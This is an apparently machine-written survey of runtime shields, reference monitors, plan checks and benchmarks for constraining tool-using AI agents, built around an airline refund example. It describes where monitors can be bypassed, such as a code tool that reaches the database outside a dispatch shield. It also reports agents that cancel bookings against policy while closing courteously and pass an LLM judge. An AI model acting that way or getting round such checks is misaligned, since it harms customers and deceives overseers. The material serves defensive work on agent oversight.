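# Safety controls outside the model for AI agents: plan checks, runtime shields, regression packs and staged rollouts

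## Agents, tool calls and the points where they can be checked

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with software tools. It reads a request, asks for a tool to run, reads the result and asks for the next one, until the task ends. Agents answer customers, write software and handle records. Their tools change databases and move money, so a model's error can affect more than the text it writes. Safety controls outside the model limit what an agent does without altering the model. Some are programs that inspect the agent's plan or individual tool calls and block any that break a rule. Others are release procedures that require each new version to pass a fixed set of tests and then widen its use gradually.

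### The loop

A language model only produces text. An ordinary program around it, called the harness, carries out the actions that some of this text requests. The harness gives the model instructions and a list of tools, each with a name and the arguments it takes. At each turn, the model writes either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. When the model writes a tool call, the harness runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and sends the updated conversation back to the model for its next turn. A run's trace is the ordered list of its tool calls, with their arguments and results.

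*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's work into perceiving, planning, acting, reflecting and learning, but doesn't treat this as a strict architecture. Many agents have no separate planning stage. In the simplest design, which is the baseline in *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), the model picks one tool call at a time and the harness runs it immediately. Other agents first write a plan, which is a finite sequence of intended actions.

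Take an airline that lets an agent handle cancellations and refunds. The agent has four tools:

| Tool | Arguments | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `look_up_booking` | booking number | returns the passenger, the amount paid and the payment method |
| `check_flown` | booking number | returns whether the passenger has already flown |
| `cancel_booking` | booking number | cancels the booking |
| `refund` | booking number, amount, destination | pays out money |

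The agent can also send messages, either to the customer in the chat or to an e-mail address it supplies. The harness handles each message as a structured request with a recipient and a text.

Suppose a customer writes that she is ill and wants her money back. The agent looks up the booking and finds that she paid $420 by credit card. It checks the flown status, which is "not flown". It then cancels the booking, refunds $420 to the same card and tells her the money is on its way. The loop doesn't enforce that order or those values, so the model could skip the flown check or refund the $600 that the customer says she paid.

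The airline's policy therefore contains five rules:

- R1: The agent checks the flown status of a booking before cancelling it.
- R2: A refund may not exceed the payment shown in the booking record.
- R3: Refunds to one customer stay under a daily cap.
- R4: No personal data goes to an unapproved recipient.
- R5: A confirmation message follows every refund.

A program needs quite different things to check R1 to R5, even though they look alike on paper. R1 concerns the order of two calls. R2 requires comparing an argument with the result of an earlier call, and R3 requires a running total kept from one conversation to the next. R4 depends on recognising personal data in free text. R5 is met only if a later event happens, so a check that can only block actions can't enforce it.

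### Where a check can step in

The earliest check comes before release, when the airline can run a new version of the agent on a regression pack, which is a set of stored test cases, using a copy of the booking system. If the new version fails, the airline can hold it back. Testers see whole runs from beginning to end, and a wrong refund costs nothing, but the tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to write down.

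Once the agent is at work, a program can check any plan it writes against the rules before the tools run. A plan that lists `cancel_booking` without `check_flown` breaks R1, and the airline can reject it while everything is still reversible. R2 is harder to check at this point because the agent hasn't looked up the booking yet, so the plan may leave the refund amount blank.

When the agent proposes a refund, the amount is no longer blank. The runtime shield, a component between the model and the tool, can then compare the $600 in the call with the $420 in the booking record. It can allow the call, block it, change it or pass it to a human employee, but it has no information about the calls still to come.

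The last chance to check the agent comes as the new version reaches more customers. The airline can first give it to a small share of them, called the canary, and watch refunds and complaints before deciding whether to expand the rollout, pause it or return to the old version. These customers bring cases that no tester wrote, but mistakes at this stage cost real money.

Researchers group these controls in similar ways. Qi and colleagues place formal verification at the planning stage, runtime shields and permission gates at the acting stage, and tamper-evident logs at every stage. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, sorts the checks by whether they happen before, during or after execution.

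### Training, prompting and permissive tools

Developers have two more familiar ways to get an agent to follow rules. They can train the model, adjusting its weights so that it is less likely to make calls that break the rules, or they can put the rules in the prompt, the text the model reads before it starts. Both methods work by influencing which call the model makes next.

Models vary in how much they use a policy written in the prompt. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service benchmark, tested this by removing the airline policy from the prompt and comparing the share of tasks solved. The share fell from 33.2% to 10.8% for gpt-4o, but only from 10.8% to 9.6% for the weaker gpt-3.5, so that model had hardly been using the policy. Both models are long out of date, and newer ones are better at applying long policies, but a rule in a prompt still has an effect only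 to the extent that the model applies it on that turn.

An outside check will stop the $600 refund every time, whatever caused the model to request it, as long as somebody wrote R2 down correctly, the program runs and the booking record is right.

How much this matters depends on the tools. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) distinguishes a permissive tool, which runs any well-formed call, from a self-enforcing one, which first checks the call against the operator's rules. In the paper's permissive example, an airline's `cancel_reservation` function confirms that the reservation exists and then cancels it, even if the policy forbids this because of the fare class or a segment already flown. The model gets a normal result back and may tell the customer that nothing is wrong, so the violation can go through without an error message. A self-enforcing tool would return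 an error and change nothing, which gives the agent a chance to correct itself.

Real systems enforce some rules in the tools and leave others to the agent. In tau-bench, a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile produces an error. For cancellations, Yao and colleagues instead put a warning in the policy: "The API does not check these for the agent".

The airline could rewrite its tools to enforce some of the rules. If the `refund` function refused any amount above the recorded payment, R2 would need no separate shield. Reddy and colleagues found that outside checks add little where the tools already enforce their own conditions. But an operator doesn't always control its tools' code, and some rules involve more than one tool. R5, for example, ties a refund to a later message, and no single function handles both.

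### The reference monitor

Computer security had a version of this problem by the early 1970s. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had to assume that a user might write a program to access files above his clearance. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the conclusions of a panel on the problem. The central idea was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do.

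Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, since a user who can alter it can switch off the protection. The system must invoke it every time, because any program allowed to bypass it becomes part of the security apparatus and needs the same scrutiny. And it must be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases. He found that GCOS III, an operating system of the time, failed the second requirement because most of it ran with the memory checks suspended. Treating the whole operating system as the mechanism didn't help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyze and test completely.

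The idea applies quite directly to agents. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing authorisation rules for agents, the agent proposes tool calls and a reference monitor checks them before execution. The agent can't edit the policy or issue its own approvals. The paper acknowledges that the monitor cannot enforce a requirement that nobody put into the policy. It also acknowledges that if a trusted directory returns a wrong address, the monitor will apply its rule correctly and still let the data go to the wrong place.

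Agent builders can most easily miss the "every time" requirement. Shields usually sit in the part of the harness that dispatches tool calls. *Kairos* (2026), a design for a monitor at the boundary of the agent's system, objects that a monitor at dispatch can check only the actions an agent declares. Suppose the airline's agent also had a tool for running code, and that code could reach the booking database. A shield that inspects calls to `cancel_booking` would miss a cancellation made that way. *Kairos* proposes isolating the agent and checking all traffic in and out. For an agent with only the four tools above, checking at dispatch would be enough.

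The checker's size also matters. Some shields use a second language model to approve each call. That model may catch things a fixed rule misses, but it is too large to test completely in Anderson's sense, so it provides weaker assurance than a short program that compares two numbers.

Anderson's panel also doubted that designers could make a system secure by adding protection afterwards, and most controls for agents are added this way. But the model emits only text, so if the harness is the only route from text to action, it is a natural place to put the monitor, though each extra route weakens that argument.

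### Safe success rate

An airline could prevent every bad refund by blocking all refunds. A useful measure therefore has to count finished work and violations together. Sah and colleagues do this with the safe success rate: the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly and without any policy violation. With n tasks, let Rᵢ be 1 if task i ends in the correct state and 0 otherwise, and let Vᵢ be 1 if the agent broke at least one rule during the task. Then

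SSR = (1/n) × Σ Rᵢ × (1 − Vᵢ)

The plain success rate is the same sum without the second factor. The difference between the two is the unsafe success rate, the share of tasks that end correctly but involve a violation along the way.

If the airline's agent handles 100 requests, reaches the correct result in 60 and breaks a rule in 15 of those 60, its success rate is 60%, its safe success rate is 45% and its unsafe success rate is 15%. The other 40 requests all count as failures, whether the agent gave up or paid money to a stranger. Measuring harm therefore also requires counting how many of all 100 runs contained a violation.

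The figure also depends on what the evaluators count. Sah and colleagues count three things: changing records before verifying the customer's identity, carrying out an irreversible transaction without the customer's explicit consent, and using invented values, such as identifiers. Other studies use different lists, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

### What tau-bench and tau2-bench measure

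Much of the evidence on these controls comes from two related benchmarks. Researchers at the company Sierra built tau-bench, also written τ-bench, which simulates a shop and an airline. The airline's database contains 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. There are 50 tasks for the airline and 115 for the shop. The agent receives a policy document and a set of tools. A second language model plays the customer, following a hidden instruction that describes who the customer is and what he or she wants. Several of the airline's rules resemble those above. For example, the agent may cancel a trip only if no segment has been flown, and refunds go to the original payment method.

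To pass a task, the agent must leave the database in the one correct final state and tell the customer any required facts. A program checks both when the conversation ends. No human judge is needed because Yao and colleagues wrote the customers' instructions so that only one outcome is right under the policy. They also report pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at the same task, which an airline would care about. In 2024, gpt-4o solved about 61% of the shop's tasks on a single attempt, but fewer than 25% on all eight of eight attempts.

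In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) added a telephone company where the simulated customer also has tools, such as switching off airplane mode, so the agent has to talk the customer through a repair. They sampled 114 tasks from 2,285 program-generated ones and score them by checking conditions in the final state, such as whether the phone has service.

Comparing databases catches errors that a reader of the conversation may miss. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, describes an airline agent that cancels a reservation against the policy and closes the chat courteously. A language model judging the transcript passed the episode, but the database comparison failed it. Human annotators confirmed 11 such forbidden changes in the study. The standard judge passed at least 10 of them, and a stronger judge passed 6.

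The final database shows little about how the agent reached it. Yao and colleagues admit that an agent can pass without getting the customer's consent. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses the tau2 airline tasks, records policy compliance separately and does not count it in the score. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), 48 of 58 runs with a perfect tau2 score contained at least one breach of procedure. This figure overstates the problem, because the most common breach across the runs studied was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the policy forbids but which need not harm anyone. An unapproved refund is more serious, so a count of violations is of little use unless it separates them by type.

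There is also an error in the other direction, because refusal is the right answer to many airline tasks and leaves the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the original airline tasks. Such an agent also makes no forbidden calls, so its safe success rate would be about 38% too. Results for a shield that blocks many calls should be compared with that baseline.

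The simulated customers also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues found simulator errors in 40% of the shop conversations they examined (12% critical) and 16% of those in the telephone domain (6% critical). According to *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, tau-bench still contains some tasks that are unsolvable or have no single right answer, even after revisions. Only some of the simulated customers press the agent to break the policy. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) looks separately at 13 airline tasks in which they do, and warns that an agent with a high overall score may still do badly where real customers press like that more often.

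## What a runtime shield is and which rules it can enforce

A runtime shield bases each decision on a record of the calls that have already run and on the call now waiting. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, writes the shield as a mathematical function, in which "substitute" means running a different call, such as a refund of $420 in place of one for $600:

g(calls already run, proposed call, outside facts) = allow, block or substitute

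The outside facts are yes-or-no answers that the shield can't work out from the calls, such as whether a recipient is on the approved list. The record holds only calls that took effect, so if the shield blocks a refund, its next decision uses the same record.

A shield is sound if it never lets a forbidden trace through, whatever sequence of calls the agent proposes. It is transparent if it never alters a permitted trace. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since blocking every call makes a shield sound and allowing every call makes it transparent. A real shield's misses and false blocks show how far it is from soundness and transparency, respectively.

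Both terms are older than AI agents. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) applied them to monitors for ordinary programs, but defined transparency more loosely than Ray does. It lets a monitor replace a permitted run with an equivalent one, where "equivalent" is defined separately for each system. Ray requires that at every step, as long as the proposals are permitted, the calls that have run are exactly the calls proposed so far. A shield that delays a permitted refund by one step fails this test, even if the refund is eventually paid. This stricter requirement determines whether a shield can enforce R5.

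### Safety, liveness and what a monitor can stop

Whether any shield can be both sound and transparent depends on the rule. A rule is a safety property if every trace that breaks it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can obey it. In symbols, where P(σ) means that trace σ obeys the rule and σ′ ≤ τ means that τ begins with σ′:

if not P(σ), then there is a finite σ′ ≤ σ such that, for every τ with σ′ ≤ τ, not P(τ)

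R1 is a rule of this kind. Once the agent cancels a booking without checking the flown status, it has broken the rule, and checking afterwards doesn't undo that.

A rule is a liveness property if every finite trace has some continuation that obeys it. R5 is a liveness property because an agent that has issued a refund without sending the message may still send it, so no unfinished trace proves that the agent broke the rule. The airline could also write a rule that combines safety and liveness, such as "check the booking before a refund and confirm the refund afterwards". Any such rule can be split into one safety property and one liveness property.

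Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which policies a mechanism can enforce if it only watches a program's steps and stops the program when the next step would break the policy. Firewalls and reference monitors like Anderson's work this way. Such a mechanism observes only one run, so the policy must be one that each run obeys or breaks regardless of other runs. The policy also can't allow later steps to repair a bad run, because the program may stop at any moment. If the mechanism rejects the beginning of a run, it must therefore reject every continuation. It must also reject a bad run after finitely many steps, because otherwise it would never stop the program. A policy that meets all these conditions is a safety property, so mechanisms of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

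Schneider points out that the converse is false, because some safety properties have no such mechanism. His discussion of availability suggests why rewording R5 wouldn't make it enforceable. A promise that nobody waits forever for a resource is not a safety property, because any wait so far could still end. Adding a fixed time limit makes it one, because a violation then happens at a definite moment. The airline could likewise require the confirmation within ten minutes of the refund. An auditor could then identify when each violation happened, but a shield still couldn't prevent any by blocking, because it can't stop time from passing and no tool call is waiting for a decision when the ten minutes run out.

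On its strictest reading, R4's ban on leaking personal data covers anything that the recipient could infer. If the agent mentions a senior discount only when the passenger is over 65, the message reveals that she is over 65 without stating it. A record of one run can't show whether this has happened, because that depends on what the agent would have written about other passengers. Schneider shows that bans on information flow in this sense are not safety properties, and that monitors meant to enforce them actually enforce something stricter. One of his examples is a ban on sending any message after the program has read a file. The airline could similarly ban e-mail to unapproved addresses once the agent has looked up a booking. A shield needs only one bit of memory to enforce that rule, but it will also block harmless e-mails.

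### Holding actions back

Many real monitors do more than stop a program. Ligatti and colleagues modelled them as edit automata, which can also suppress an action the program attempts or insert one on its behalf. They proved that edit automata can enforce more than safety properties, including some liveness properties and some rules that are neither safety nor liveness properties.

To enforce R5, the automaton holds a requested payment in a buffer. If the program then requests to send the confirmation, the automaton releases both. If the program never makes that second request, the payment never goes out, so no confirmation is needed.

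Ray uses almost the same rule, "every payment has a later confirmation", to show how irreversible actions can force a shield to give up either transparency or soundness. Suppose the agent proposes a refund and the shield must decide immediately, without knowing whether the agent will later confirm it. If the shield blocks the refund, it has altered a trace that might have been permitted, so it isn't transparent. If it allows the refund, the payment can't be undone, and if the agent never confirms it, the trace breaks R5 and the shield isn't sound. Substituting another action doesn't help, because a different action would alter the permitted trace and an equivalent payment would be just as irreversible.

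The airline could queue its refunds, and Ray accepts that edit automata can enforce the rule where actions can wait. The impossibility therefore depends on requiring permitted calls to run at once. How reasonable that requirement is depends on the tool. A queued refund has no result yet for the model to read, so the harness would have to return something like "pending", and the agent would then confirm a payment that hasn't happened. This may be tolerable for refunds, because customers expect to wait a few days for their money. It is less tolerable when booking the last seat on a flight, since somebody else may take the seat while the call waits.

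### Ray's theorem

Ray's main theorem applies to any rule that permits at least one trace. A sound and transparent shield for such a rule exists exactly when the rule is a safety property and the shield has the right kind of memory to distinguish traces that still comply with the rule from traces that have broken it. The theorem assumes that the outside facts are given and correct.

Ray's shield is an automaton, a machine that is always in one of finitely many states and changes state with each call. Its memory also includes counters and a fixed number of registers, which store values such as the identity of the logged-in customer. There may be a separate counter for each customer, which starts at zero when that customer first appears. The number of customers needn't have a limit, because only finitely many have appeared at any moment.

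One half of the proof shows how to build the shield. If the rule is a safety property and the automaton can recognise good traces, the shield runs the automaton alongside the agent. For each proposed call, the shield checks which state the automaton would enter next. If that state is bad, it blocks the call and leaves the automaton in its current state. Otherwise it allows the call. The shield is sound because a trace can break a safety property only if a particular call moves the automaton into a bad state, and the shield blocks that call. It is transparent because a permitted trace never leads to a bad state.

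The other half shows that no shield can be both sound and transparent for any other kind of rule. Suppose such a shield exists for a rule that is not a safety property. Then there is a forbidden trace x such that every finite sequence of calls at the start of x also begins some permitted trace. If the calls of x are proposed to the shield one at a time, the calls so far could always be the start of a permitted trace, so transparency requires the shield to allow each one. The shield therefore allows all of x and isn't sound, which contradicts the assumption.

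The memory condition comes from using the shield as a test. The test runs the shield on any finite trace and rejects the trace at the first call the shield doesn't allow. It accepts exactly the traces that are still good, and it uses no memory beyond the shield's.

Even a shield that runs an arbitrary computer program or makes random choices can enforce only safety properties. Substitution doesn't add any enforceable rules either, but it can disrupt the task less, because an agent whose $600 refund is changed to $420 may still be able to finish. Ray treats human approval the same way, but only on the assumption that the human never approves a forbidden call.

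The theorem also doesn't describe how the agent responds to a block. In practice the agent may try again or look for another way to complete the task. Soundness covers those attempts, because it holds for every sequence of proposals, but the theorem doesn't establish whether the customer ever gets her refund.

### The airline's five rules

| Rule | Kind of property | What the shield needs | Can it be sound and transparent? |
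|---|---|---|---|
| R1: flown check before cancelling | safety | one flag per booking | yes |
| R2: refund no higher than the payment | safety | the payment from the booking record | yes, if the record is right |
| R3: daily cap per customer | safety | a total per customer and day, and a trusted clock | yes |
| R4: no personal data to unapproved recipients | safety, given a test for personal data | the approved list and the test | only if the test is always right |
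| R5: confirmation after every refund | liveness | knowledge of later calls | no |

R1 takes the least memory. The shield sets a flag when `check_flown` runs for a booking and blocks `cancel_booking` for any booking without one.

R2 needs a fact from outside the record, which in Ray's model contains calls and their arguments but not the tools' results. The harness can look up the payment and supply a yes or no for whether the proposed refund exceeds it. The rule applies to each refund separately, so two refunds of $420 on the same $420 booking both pass. To stop the second, the airline needs a rule about the total refunded per booking, which requires a counter.

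R3 already has a counter and closely resembles one of Ray's examples, a daily cap on transfers to each recipient. The shield keeps a separate total for each pair of customer and day. Say the cap is $1,000 and a customer received $700 in refunds this morning. Another refund of $420 would bring her total to $1,120, so the shield blocks it. Tomorrow her total starts at zero without a reset, because the new date makes a new pair. The date has to come from a clock that the agent can't influence. The totals have to outlast the conversation, or the customer could start a new chat and collect another $1,000.

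R4 is a safety property if there is a reliable way to tell whether a text contains personal data, and Ray's theorem then applies. In practice, a fallible judge makes that decision, which is a problem for whoever turns the written policy into a specification.

The shield can't enforce R5 because the agent breaks this rule by not making a call. A shield that also had a timer and the power to insert calls could send the confirmation itself, but then it would be doing part of the agent's job. Another option is to require, before the first tool runs, that the agent's plan include the confirmation step.

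### Rules that nobody can fully analyze

If the airline's specification grows to several hundred lines, an engineer may also want to know whether a particular rule can ever block anything, because a rule that can't is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no program can answer this question for every possible specification if the rules may use two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero.

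The proof uses Minsky machines, which are simple computers with two counters and a finite list of instructions. No general method can decide whether such a machine will ever halt. Ray writes the machine's instructions into the specification so that each tool call advances the machine by one step, and makes halting the forbidden state. The rule can then fire only if the machine halts, so a program that could identify rules that can never fire could also solve the halting problem for these machines. The shield can still enforce this specification, because deciding on the next call takes only one step of the machine.

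The engineer's question can be answered if counters only go up, each test compares a counter only with a fixed number, and a call that concerns one customer reads and changes only that customer's counters. Two simplifications reduce the analysis to finitely many cases. With a cap of $1,000, totals of $1,001 and $50,000 have the same consequences, so the analysis can treat everything above the cap as one value. And since one customer's calls don't affect another's counters, a rule that can fire when there are many customers can also fire when there is only one. The analysis needs memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the specification, but its running time may grow much faster.

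R1 and R3 fit within these restrictions. So do limits on calls per hour, provided a trusted clock supplies the hour, and a ban on sending anything after a user has withdrawn access. A rule that a customer may not redeem more vouchers than the airline has issued to her does not fit, because it compares two counters. The airline's shield could still enforce that rule, but the airline could no longer be sure that a tool can always find dead rules in its specification.

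These results depend on their proofs being correct. Ray ran a program that compared the full and simplified versions of the analysis in small cases, with caps up to three and traces up to five calls, but describes this as a regression check, not a machine-checked proof.

### Shields that look ahead

For the first four rules, blocking is a safe default because a blocked call changes nothing and a good trace stays good. Machines that move in the physical world often have no such default. Ray places the agent shield in a line of work that includes Bloem and colleagues (2015) and Alshiekh and colleagues (2018), whose shields guard systems that act in a changing environment. Researchers have used these shields mostly in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error and some errors are too serious to allow.

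To build a shield of this older kind, the designer describes the environment as a set of states and lists, for each action in each state, the states it may lead to. The computation then works backwards from harm. Let W₀ be the set of states that are not themselves bad, and let

Wᵢ₊₁ = the states in Wᵢ where at least one action leads only to states in Wᵢ

Each round removes the states from which the system can no longer guarantee staying in the set. When a round removes nothing, the remaining set W contains exactly the states from which the system can stay safe forever. The shield allows an action only if every state it may lead to is in W.

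In a simple example, a robot moves along a corridor with a charger at one end. Squares 1 to 4 are numbered by their distance in steps from the charger. The battery holds four units, and each turn uses one unit whether the robot moves one square or waits. Reaching the charger refills the battery, even if the robot arrives with nothing left. A state is bad if the battery is empty and the robot is not at the charger.

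With one unit left, the robot survives the next turn only if it reaches the charger, which it can do only from square 1. The first round therefore removes squares 2, 3 and 4 at a charge of one. With two units, the next turn leaves one, so the robot must be able to reach square 1 or the charger on that turn, and the second round removes squares 3 and 4 at a charge of two. The third round removes square 4 at a charge of three, and a fourth removes nothing.

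| Charge left | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | safe | safe | safe | out in round 3 |
| 2 | safe | safe | out in round 2 | out in round 2 |
| 1 | safe | out in round 1 | out in round 1 | out in round 1 |

The robot may enter a square only if its remaining charge is at least the distance back to the charger. Starting with a full battery, it enters square 1 with three units and square 2 with two. There the shield allows it only to turn back, because going on to square 3 or waiting on square 2 would leave it with one unit, too little to reach the charger. A check that only tested whether the next turn would empty the battery would allow both of these moves.

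*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives the same two guarantees for this kind of shield under other names. The shield keeps every system out of the bad states (soundness), and it never interferes with a system that would have stayed out of them anyway (transparency).

The robot needs the backward computation because its battery drains even when it does nothing. If an agent can always wait without breaking a rule, the backward computation removes no states, so W is the same as W₀ and checking the next action is enough. This is true of the airline's agent under R1 to R4. It would no longer be true if the airline also let the agent move passengers to other flights and added a rule that no passenger may be left without a seat overnight. A shield that let the agent cancel the old seat and then blocked the new booking would leave the passenger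 without a seat, so it would have to check that a permitted new booking was available before allowing the cancellation.

Looking ahead also makes shields harder to combine. Schneider shows that if the airline runs a separate blocking monitor for each rule and the agent takes only actions that all of them allow, the combination enforces all the rules. But if one robot shield allows only a move to the left and another allows only a move to the right, together they leave the robot no move. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves. Its method computes a shield for each possible safety requirement in advance. At run time it keeps only the actions that all the relevant shields allow, then repeatedly removes any that now lead to dead ends. Computing a new shield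 from scratch at each step took up to five times as long. The method treats all territory that the robot's sensors haven't reached as unsafe.

### Shields that accept some risk

On a slippery floor, every move may carry a small chance of a fall. A shield that allowed only zero-risk actions would then forbid almost everything, so probabilistic shields use a risk limit instead. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a tool that computes a risk for each action in each state. The risk is the probability of eventual harm if the system takes the action and then behaves as safely as it can. The shield allows an action if its risk is within a limit that the user sets, such as 5%. If no action in a state meets the limit, the shield allows the least risky ones.

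A limit on each action doesn't limit the risk of the whole run. A system that twice takes a 10% chance of harm has a total risk of 19%. Heck and colleagues prove that once a rule tolerates some risk, there are environments in which no shield can both keep every system within the rule's limit and leave alone every system that is already within it.

The proof needs only five states. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into room A or room B, and in either room it can behave safely or do something that is certain to cause harm. The rule allows at most a 50% chance of harm. A robot that misbehaves in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but one that misbehaves in both always causes harm. When the robot misbehaves in A, the shield can't tell whether the robot would also have misbehaved in B. If the shield blocks it, it may be interfering with a robot that is within the limit. If the shield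 allows misbehaviour in both rooms, it lets through a robot that always causes harm.

Designers therefore have to choose which guarantee to weaken. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes that the robot would have behaved as safely as possible in the room it didn't enter. It never blocks a robot that is within the limit, but it lets some dangerous ones through. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other room. It keeps every robot within the limit, but in their experiments it allowed no more than a zero-risk shield would. They also build shields from logs of past runs, permitting a new choice only if the worst permitted behaviour stays within the limit. These shields were safe and allowed much more, as long as they were updated only between runs. Updating a shield during a run can let unsafe behaviour through, even if each version is safe by itself.

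An airline would have the same difficulty enforcing a rule that at most one refund in a thousand may go to the wrong account, because a shield that decides about one conversation has no information about what the agent would have done in the others.

All these risk calculations assume that the designer knows the environment. The tool that Pranger and Könighofer describe needs a model with the probability of each outcome, and they regard writing that model as the main remaining obstacle for users. Errors in those probabilities make the calculated risks wrong as well.

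Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, drop the assumption that the probabilities are known. They try each action many times in a simulator and calculate a range for each probability instead of a single estimate. If a robot never slips in 100 trials, the single estimate of its chance of slipping is zero, but a 95% range of the kind they use extends to about 3.6%. Their shield guards against the worst combination of values within the ranges. Its guarantee holds with a stated confidence, 95% in the experiments.

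They tested the shield in two versions each of three simulated environments, with up to 20,000 trials per action in each state. The robust shields met the required level of safety throughout. Shields built on single estimates often fell below it when trials were few, though they tended to earn higher rewards. In one version of Pacman, the ranges estimated from small samples were so wide that no shield could guarantee the required safety. The safety figures come from 15 test runs for each of three random seeds, too few to reveal a rare failure. The mathematical guarantee is stronger evidence, but it holds only if the simulator matches the real environment and the designer knows either which outcomes are possible or how rare the rarest one can be.

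No airline has a list of everything its customers may write, or the probability of each message. It doesn't need either to enforce R1 to R4, because a block is safe whatever the customer or the model does next.

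## From a written policy to rules a program can check

Before a shield can enforce a specification, somebody has to derive it from the airline's written policy. An engineer can translate five short rules by hand, but real policies have many more clauses and change over time. Several recent systems therefore let a language model draft the rules and then try to catch its mistakes.

### One sentence, translated

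Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, take their example from tau-bench's airline policy. One sentence there lets a customer cancel within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline cancelled the flight. Otherwise she can cancel an economy ticket only if she has travel insurance, and the agent must get her explicit confirmation first. The researchers, who work at IBM, split the sentence into three clauses and attach all of them to the tool that cancels reservations. For the `cancel_booking` tool, the combined rule might read:

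allow if (she booked within the last 24 hours, or the airline cancelled the flight, or the ticket is not economy, or she has insurance) and she has confirmed

The program can check everything in the brackets against the airline's records and a trusted clock. But the confirmation exists only in the conversation, and the sentence doesn't define it. If the agent lists two bookings and the customer answers "yes" once, she may have confirmed both cancellations or only the first. A human employee would use judgment, but for the program, someone has to decide in advance how to treat that answer.

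Some translation errors are much easier to notice than others. If the translator leaves out the clause about flights the airline cancelled, the shield blocks requests from the passengers with the best claim, and they will complain. But the shield raises no error if the translator leaves out the confirmation requirement and the agent then cancels a booking because of a misunderstanding.

The translator can also attach a rule to the wrong tool. R2 compares the refund amount with the payment, but `cancel_booking` takes only a booking number, so if R2 is attached to that tool, there is no amount to compare. The shield then blocks every cancellation or none, depending on how it treats a missing value. If the confirmation rule is attached to every tool, the customer has to approve each harmless lookup.

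Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, found such errors in rules that a language model extracted from the tau2-bench policies. The model's confirmation rule for the airline covered eight tools that only look things up or calculate. For the shop, the model turned a clause about authenticating the user first into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication. That included the two lookups that perform authentication, so no conversation could have got past the rule.

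### How often the translation is wrong

The most quoted figures come from *Planetarium* (2024), a benchmark in which a model translates an English description of a planning problem into PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A program then checks whether the result is equivalent to the correct PDDL description. GPT-4o's output looked valid in 94.4% of cases but was correct in only 24.8%. Dantas and colleagues report in their review that the best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%, so the range "24.8% to 34.2%" describes two models on one benchmark.

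They give this result their lowest certainty rating, Very Low, which means the true figure probably differs substantially. Seven of their nine main claims have the same rating. The evidence is also indirect for the airline, because the benchmark covers three toy domains, such as stacking blocks, and describing a puzzle is a different task from restating a refund rule. GPT-4o is long out of date.

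The gap between producing a well-formed rule and producing one with the right meaning probably does carry over. For temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, the review finds with Moderate certainty that more than 90% of translations by leading models are well formed. For open-ended domains, it found no study in which fewer than 10% of translations had the wrong meaning.

The errors that Yu and colleagues counted are closer to the airline's problem. Their compiler, NOMOS, uses a language model to propose rules. Each rule specifies the tools it applies to, a condition, and the policy sentence it came from. People write a fixed list of possible conditions in advance, along with code to evaluate each one. The model processes the policy five times, and NOMOS keeps only the rules proposed in a majority of those runs.

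An ordinary program also checks each candidate rule against the tools' definitions. It tests whether the guarded tool takes the argument the rule needs and whether any tool could satisfy the rule's condition. It also looks for rules that block the tool that would satisfy them, and for rules that require confirmation for lookups. The program repairs faulty rules where it can and otherwise discards them.

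| | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the model | 79 | 53 |
| Candidates with a structural fault | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |
| Rules left after repairs, voting and merging of duplicates | 10 | 5 |

Yu and colleagues tested the compiler without any of these checks on a separate, fixed set of candidates. It produced 14 airline rules, 8 of which could not work, and 5 shop rules, 3 of which could not work. A larger commercial model made two of the same kinds of mistake. One of its rules required authentication for all 14 airline tools, although none of them can authenticate anybody.

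With the repaired rules in force, the share of the airline agent's record-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. The agent also made only a third as many record-changing calls. In the shop, the share fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The researchers counted violations using separate rules they had written by hand. Of the 40 remaining violations in the shop, 21 broke two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule. The model had proposed rules from only 8 of the 12 sections of the shop's policy and 6 of the 8 sections of the airline's, and structural checks can't find clauses that the model never translated.

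IBM's system has a similar weakness. Zwerdling and colleagues compile the policy into ordinary code, with one guard function for each tool. In the first stage, a model links policy passages to tools. GPT-4o found 77% of the passages that belonged to a tool, and 88% of its links were correct. The other models found between 55% and 83% of the passages. The researchers worry more about missing passages than irrelevant ones, because an expert can delete an irrelevant passage more easily than notice a missing one. Adding irrelevant text to the policy lowered GPT-4o's combined score by 9% to 18%.

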